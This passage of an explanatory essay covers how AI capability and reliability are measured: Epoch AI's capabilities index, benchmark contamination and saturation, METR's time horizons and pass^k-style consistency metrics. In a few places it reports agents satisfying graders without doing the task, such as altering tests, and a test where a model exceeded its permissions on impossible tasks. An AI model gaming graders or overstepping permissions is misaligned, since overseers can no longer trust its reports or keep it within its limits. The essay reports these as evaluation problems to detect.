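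Schools deal with this problem through item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies a similar idea to models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the capability of the model, which is its ECI.
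- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale.
- α is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.368, which the formula converts to a score of 59%. ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so the same model should score 72% there. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability near that difficulty, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

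Converting each score p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), turns the formula into a straight line. Each extra ECI point then adds the same amount to the log-odds, 0.08 on WeirdML, whether the model is weak or strong.

At the start Epoch AI knows only the scores. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all of them together, and models that took the same benchmarks link the rest of the data. The result for each model is a range of plausible values, and Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. These values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

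| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending that trend to mid-November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for the next leading model.

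Small differences in ECI mean little, because every new result can shift the whole fit. Claude Opus 5 had an ECI of 159 when The Decoder covered its release in July 2026 and almost 162 in the September data. The September interval ran from 159 to 165, so the two figures are compatible, but someone comparing two models using scores from different months could easily have mistaken the shift for progress.

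A single index also does not show where a model is strong or weak, so Epoch AI calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, meaning it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. It scores 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

The index's main limitation for judging AGI is that it has no human baseline. An ECI of 166 shows that a model is well ahead of GPT-5, but not whether it matches a well-educated adult. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so a single number can't express their difficulty for both. The paper therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one.

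### Leaked tests and tests that are too easy

All these methods fail if the model has already seen the answers. Benchmark questions often get into training data from the internet, which researchers call contamination, and some companies deliberately train on questions very similar to the test. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or write new ones of the same kind. A large drop in the score suggests that the model had memorized the originals. In the ECI, contamination may show up as one score far above what the formula predicts from the model's other results. But a specialized model would produce the same pattern, and no single score would stand out if a developer had trained for most of the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers.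 If so, these models are further behind than their scores suggest.

Private questions are the best protection, but changing the questions can also change the ranking. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber, follows the testing company Artificial Analysis's index through one week in September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, on which scores had become too high to be useful, and the gap shrank to two points. Three days after that, following another change of tests, both models scored 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Over the same week, the share of private questions rose from 20% to 45%.

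Neither model had changed, so a five-point lead on an index can depend entirely on which tests its makers include. Because the tests and the private share changed together, the figures can't show how much of Fable 5.1's lead came from memorized answers.

GPQA Diamond has become saturated, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum. A benchmark can become saturated within months. On the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI then reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

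Under the ECI formula, a rise from 50% to 51% on WeirdML corresponds to half an ECI point, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to almost nine. Near the top, a couple of badly written questions can therefore hide a large difference between two models. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument with a limited range. Questions of similar difficulty measure precisely within a narrow range. Mixing difficulties widens the range but adds noise, unless the benchmark has many more questions.

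Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It could therefore become unable to place new models if benchmarks saturate faster than researchers write harder ones. The psychological battery has a milder version of this weakness, because a model that has passed all the thresholds in a domain cannot score any higher there.

### Scores that depend on how the test was run

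To measure a system's capability, testers have to create conditions in which it can perform well, which researchers call elicitation. The Decoder reports that Vals.ai, another testing company, ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at five levels of reasoning effort. The model scored 76.7% at the lowest level, 82% at the next, 89.8% at the middle one and about 88% at the two highest. Vals.ai found that at high effort the model tends to write more complicated programs, which contain more errors. Testing only at the lowest level would have underestimated the model's best score by 13 points, and testing only at the highest would have underestimated it by about 2.

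The choice of setting can also decide which model is ahead. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its maximum effort, and that one setting lower the two are tied at 62.

Sometimes a tester's requests do not reach the intended model. Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests for Fable 5 to a weaker model, and several independent organizations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on one benchmark, ProgramBench, all the tasks were passed to the weaker model. A Fable 5 score on that benchmark would therefore have measured the weaker model's performance.

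If the score rises after the tester allows more effort, improves the scaffold or rewrites the instructions, the earlier elicitation was weak. A low score is therefore only a lower limit on capability. A tester who tries many setups should confirm the best one on fresh questions, because the highest of many noisy results is partly due to luck.

Scores can also be too high because the agent has satisfied the grader without doing the task. A coding agent might, for instance, alter the tests that check its program. One commentator, thezvi, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Testers can check for this problem by reading transcripts and having people regrade a sample of the answers.

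Another check is to include tasks that no honest agent could complete. OpenAI built a related test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Exceeding permissions differs from fooling a grader, but in both cases the agent puts the score above its instructions.

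### Human tests given to machines

A test that measures one ability in people may measure something else in a machine. GPT-4 got no points for recognizing letters, a skill tested by questions such as how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry". An adult who failed that question would probably have trouble reading, but GPT-4 got two of the three points for reading comprehension and full points for writing, which includes whole essays. It received words in chunks instead of letter by letter, so the question mostly tested its input format.

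Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning, asks people to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of 2025 did worse than most people on the images. When the models received the same problems as text, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and exceeded those of most people. Similarly, models' scores on ARC-AGI puzzles fell sharply when an engineer enlarged the puzzles without altering their logic, a change people would hardly notice.

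Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' weakness was in perception more than in reasoning. That is probably right, although the text version may also be easier, since whoever described the picture had already picked out the relevant shapes. Either way, a reasoning score based only on the images would have been misleading. Evaluators can check for this by presenting the same problem in several formats and comparing the scores.

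Tools can also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures how well it searches, even if the people in the comparison can search too. Running the test both with and without tools would be more informative, because the score without tools shows what the model remembers, while the score with them is closer to the performance an employer would get.

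## Measuring the length of task a system can finish

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reports a model's capability as the time a skilled person would need for the same task, which is easier to interpret than an ECI score for anyone who doesn't know that index. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Many forecasts of AGI start from METR's chart of these horizons, so they depend partly on how reliable METR's estimates are.

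### From timed experts to a curve

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to projects that would take a person about 30 hours, and a program scores each result.

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas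 an ordinary average would make it two and a half.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task, without human help. Software and people look for runs in which the agent cheated the grader, and reviewers correct those scores.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length. For each agent, METR uses this formula:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

- p is the predicted chance of success, so the left side is the log-odds.
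- t is the human time for the task, here in minutes.
- a is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task.
- b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

A computer finds the a and b that best fit all the runs. At 50% the log-odds are 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80% they are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b). For example, an agent with a = 6 and b = 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

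A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together doesn't lengthen the horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

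### The growth of the horizons

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

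When METR introduced the method in March 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

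METR's latest update, of 20 November 2026, uses a new task suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as far longer and more open-ended, with some requiring judgement. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

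The estimates for the strongest models are the least certain. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had at the time, so its 95% interval ran from 5 hours to 66. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The intervals for leading models often overlap, so comparing two of these models by their horizons requires checking the intervals first.

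### Why the success rate matters

Gary Marcus has objected that a 50% success rate is too low a bar. An employee who failed half their assignments would soon lose the job. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first tested the model, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

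Is a gap that large surprising? The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested a simple rule for how success falls with length. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. A long task might, for example, consist of many steps, any of which can go fatally wrong. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

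p = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on half of the one-hour tasks, a quarter of the two-hour tasks and an eighth of the three-hour tasks. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate, t = h × log₂(1/p). For Opus 4.5, with h = 289 minutes:

- at 80%, t = 289 × log₂(1/0.8) = 289 × 0.322 = 93 minutes
- at 99%, t = 289 × log₂(1/0.99) = 289 × 0.0145 = 4.2 minutes

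The 80% figure is more than three times METR's 27 minutes. A logistic curve can match both of METR's points, because its slope is free to vary:

1. Going from 289 minutes to 27 makes the task 10.7 times shorter, which is the same as halving it 3.42 times.
2. Over that distance the log-odds rise from 0 to 1.386, so each halving adds 1.386 ÷ 3.42 = 0.405.
3. A success rate of 99% means log-odds of ln 99 = 4.595, which takes 4.595 ÷ 0.405 = 11.3 halvings.
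4. Halving 289 minutes 11.3 times leaves 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The two curves agree exactly at 50% and differ by a factor of almost 40 at 99%. The match at 80% doesn't show that the logistic curve is correct, because METR used a logistic curve to get the 27 minutes. Even if the logistic curve is correct, the 99% horizon is very uncertain. If the 80% horizon were 40 minutes instead of 27, which is a small change for data this noisy, the 99% horizon would be 25 seconds instead of 7.

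METR's data can't establish a 99% horizon, and METR doesn't publish one. It explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that short tasks are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. For example, if the grader were faulty on one task in fifty, even a perfect agent could not score above 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar, but this is a guess about growth and does not give a starting value for the 99% horizon.

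Marcus's objection is a good reason not to hand a model 12-hour jobs just because it has a 12-hour horizon. It is a weaker objection to comparing models at 50% success, since that is the point on the curve we can estimate most precisely from a given number of runs.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In an analysis by another researcher, Gus Hamilton, a more flexible formula fitted the data better:

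p = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ (kappa) sets the shape. When κ is 1, the model is the same as Ord's original. When κ is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Success then declines more slowly on long tasks than a half-life predicts, but is lower than predicted on short ones. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a half-life.

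That may have conceded too much, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose that at every task length, the agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 42% of five-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that 27% of attempts fail in the first hour and only about 7% of the surviving ones fail in the fifth. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the average rate falls because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed.

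The same curve is even compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task, so Zhao examines repeated runs of the same task. In METR's older data, the runs from five leading models are evidence against a falling or constant failure rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. With the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

This matters to anyone deciding what to delegate. If the differences are mainly between tasks, an agent's owner can look for the kind it handles well and delegate only those, as with the steady agent in the first section. If the risk of failure falls after a difficult start in every long task, it would make more sense to watch the first hour and then leave the agent alone.

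### Tasks that are tidier than real work

METR's tasks need clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most work has neither. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and thinks the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. The original tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake has severe consequences in very few.

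METR has also rated its tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16 for the earlier suites, with no task above 8.

METR largely agrees with this criticism. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of a program scoring it. It also says its human times are for a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who already knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of that person's work. The more open-ended tasks in the November update address part of the problem, but figures from inside AI companies suggest that a lot of it remains. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates 80% horizons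 of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

A model that can finish a tidy ten-hour programming task can do something that a model limited to tidy ten-minute tasks cannot, so Witkin goes too far when he says it is hard to name anything of substance that the benchmark measures. But the measured length applies only to that kind of task. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single length marks the point at which a system becomes generally intelligent.

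### Human times that nobody measured

The January 2026 suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on only five of them. For the others it used estimates, for example from the person who wrote the task. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks in the whole suite as having a time set by an expert's judgement. Estimates are therefore more common among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models.

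Witkin also complains that METR's human sample is small and biased towards its staff's peers. METR says that most of its contractors went to one of the world's top 100 universities, which doesn't really address the complaint. If the contractors are faster than typical professionals, METR would underestimate how long every task takes, and so underestimate every model's horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post from late November 2026, tests how much such errors matter by recalculating the horizons with the human times treated as uncertain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. METR's averages also leave out people who tried and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version.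 If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift by the same factor too, which leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than any individual horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

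### Equal jumps that aren't equally hard

In METR's formula, each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed the public results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to show how difficulty rises with the time humans need. They also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and similar tasks to have similar difficulty.

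Difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. A typical 25-minute task in this set is scarcely harder for an AI model than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fitting, mostly because they improved predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

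They don't dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's original horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of the models' ability at these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are somewhat misleading.

The flat stretch is a problem for forecasts because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If week-long tasks turn out to be scarcely harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons could jump from a day to a week after a modest improvement in the models. They could also stall if longer tasks become harder unusually fast. In other fields, how long a task takes people may predict very little about how hard it is for AI, as METR found when it tried the method on understanding videos.

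### Comparing agents with people at each length

People fail at long tasks too. Only a third of the professionals who tried the 16-hour tasks succeeded, so a 50% success rate on those tasks is better than theirs. Instead of using a fixed threshold, researchers can plot the success rates of people and of the AI agent against task length and find where the curves cross.

Hamilton's formula can illustrate this, because he also fitted it to the human attempts. As Zhao reports, he found a κ of about 0.37 for people, which means that their success falls more slowly with length than that of the AI models. Take an imaginary agent with a κ of 0.75, and suppose that it and the people both succeed on half of all four-hour tasks:

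| Task length | People succeed | Agent succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 66% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 31% | 14% |

This agent does better than people on tasks shorter than four hours and worse on longer ones. That four-hour boundary is more meaningful than one set by an arbitrary success rate of 50% or 80%, and it is closer to what most definitions of AGI require, since they set a human level. It also partly addresses Marcus's objection, because he judges reliability by a human standard.

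The comparison requires good data on human failures, which are harder to collect than data on completion times. METR asks people to work as fast as possible, so some may give up on a task they would have finished at their own job, where they could take longer or ask a colleague. The crossing point also depends on whom METR hires. Once an agent does better than people at every length tested, the curves no longer cross, so the method can show that the agent is ahead but can't give it a horizon.

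### What a time horizon combines

A long horizon requires the capability to do the work and the persistence to keep track of what has been done and to notice and repair mistakes. An agent can fail a ten-hour task because it couldn't do one of the steps, or because it lost track of what it was doing even though each step was easy for it. The horizon is the same in both cases, so only the transcript can help tell them apart.

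The horizon partly reflects reliability too, since an agent that makes careless errors will fail more long tasks. But the curve averages over tasks and runs, so a steady agent and an erratic one can have the same horizon. Real agents are steadier than one would expect from a 50% success rate. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if only task length mattered.

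The agents work without human help during METR's tests, so a long horizon is evidence that a system can finish long tasks alone. The horizon doesn't measure how much freedom people give the system.

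## Measuring reliability with repeated and altered runs

To tell a consistent agent from an erratic one, testers have to run every task several times and keep the results for each task separate. They also have to make small changes between runs, such as rewording the request, because users phrase the same request differently.

### Success at least once and success every time

Researchers summarize repeated runs with two measures whose names differ by one character. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averages over the tasks. For the two agents from the first section, with k = 5:

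| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 0.6⁵ = 8% |

Pass@k suits tasks where a person or program can recognize a correct answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Most of that gain disappears without a good checker. A further trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when automatic tests selected from 100 attempts at each, but only 44.5% when the selected attempt was the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

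In customer service, the customer gets the agent's first attempt, so nobody can filter out the failed ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, together with a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The agent can look up and change orders, and it has a written policy to follow. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent mentioned the right amounts. The program doesn't check whether the agent asked the customer to confirm the return before processing it,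 so an agent that broke the policy by skipping this step would still pass.

An agent using GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore much steadier than the erratic agent. It could do some tasks dependably and others only now and then.

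Suppose testers run a task n times and see c successes. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, but on average it is too high, because it amounts to drawing k runs at random and allowing the same run to come up twice. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is too low. Yao and colleagues instead count groups of k different runs:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

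C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs and k is 2, the runs form ten possible pairs. Both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, so the task counts as 30% towards pass^2. Both failed in one pair, so the task counts as 90% towards pass@2. The simpler formulas would give 36% and 84%.

### Twelve metrics for four dimensions

Pass^k covers only consistency, one of the four dimensions of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measure all four with twelve metrics, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

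| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by type | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay about the same |
| Robustness | Fault | Success when tools break down |
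| | Environment | Success when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Success when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent keeps to the rules |
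| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

**Outcome consistency** averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An earlier preprint misstated this calculation, so the range of 30% to 75% in Rabanser and colleagues' essay for general readers is out of date.

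With only a few runs, luck raises the score. Over five runs the erratic agent would average about 0.23, because it sometimes solves a task four or five times by chance. The score also counts repeated failure as consistency, so a weak agent can look fairly consistent however erratic it is. An agent with a 13% chance of solving each task would score 0.55 even with unlimited runs. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, gives no credit for failures because it divides pass^k by the average success rate. For k = 5, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.13.

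**Prompt robustness** is the success rate on reworded requests divided by the success rate on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 70% to 63% scores 0.9. The same ratio is used for fault robustness, where tools are broken, and environment robustness, where formats are changed.

**The Brier score** compares the agent's stated confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

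Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 from a maximum score of 1 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. (Statisticians usually don't subtract the Brier score from 1, so in most other publications a lower score is better.) An agent that is right 70% of the time and always says it is 70% confident is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.79, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. If it said 95% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, it would score 0.97.

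**Discrimination** measures only that ability to separate good answers from bad. Testers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Suppose an agent was 90%, 80% and 60% confident in three successes, and 70% and 50% confident in two failures. The success had the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so discrimination is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. An agent with high discrimination is useful even if its percentages are wrong, because its owner can accept the most confident half of its work and have people check the rest.

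**The safety score** uses a product that engineers call risk:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A run counts 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether its worst violation is of low, medium or high severity. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. Because the safety score multiplies the violation rate by severity, it can be the same for both kinds of failure. An agent that breaks a trivial rule in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that deletes a company's records in 1% of runs. Anyone using the score should also look at the violation rate, the severity and the worst single case.

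Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score from the other three dimensions. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters.

### How the study altered the runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, under several conditions:

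- **Repeats.** The agents did each task five times, with the deliberate randomness in word choice turned off where the model allowed it.
- **Rewording.** GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitate hurried users, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- **Faults.** One tool call in five ran into a simulated timeout, server error or similar problem.
- **Format changes.** A departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, for example, and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
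- **Confidence.** After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
- **Violations.** GPT-4o read the transcripts and looked for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

The fault test was gentler than "one call in five" suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the real software worked the same way, only about a tenth of the faults, or 2% of all calls, reached the agent.

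Rewording can also change a task's meaning, so an agent could lose points for the rewriter's mistake. In one of the paper's examples, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags in total, which could change what the airline should charge. That example uses a different style of rewording from the one used for the main results.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of real work, and that they tried only one scaffold on each. The scaffold could matter a lot, since Pan and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately broken connections in which reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model. The safety results also depend on judgements by GPT-4o, which is much older than the newest agents it judged. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use.

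### What the study found

On Princeton's *Benchmark* dashboard for GAIA, outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. The most accurate agent, which succeeds 79.2% of the time, and the least accurate, which succeeds 12.9% of the time, both score 0.84. That score is more impressive for the more accurate agent, because an agent with a 79.2% chance of success on every task would score only 0.34, while one with a 12.9% chance would score 0.55.

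Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can approach a task in more ways and so varies more. That is plausible, but small models fail more often, and outcome consistency gives a high score to a model that fails every time, so the formula may explain part of the difference.

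Nearly every agent scored close to 1 for coping with faults and format changes. But few faults may have reached the agents, so this is weak evidence that they could handle a serious breakdown. Rewording the requests lowered performance more. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, which means the most sensitive agent lost about a third of its successes. The effect was smaller on τ-bench, probably because a customer-service agent has few actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different web search.

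Calibration has improved in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent has the lowest discrimination score, 0.57. That agent's confidence is barely better than guessing at identifying its own mistakes. This is a serious weakness in a system that works without supervision, because it has to recognize which tasks it needs help with.

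Princeton also publishes scores for each agent on the 26 airline tasks. These come from *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
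| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm severity | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| Safety | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |

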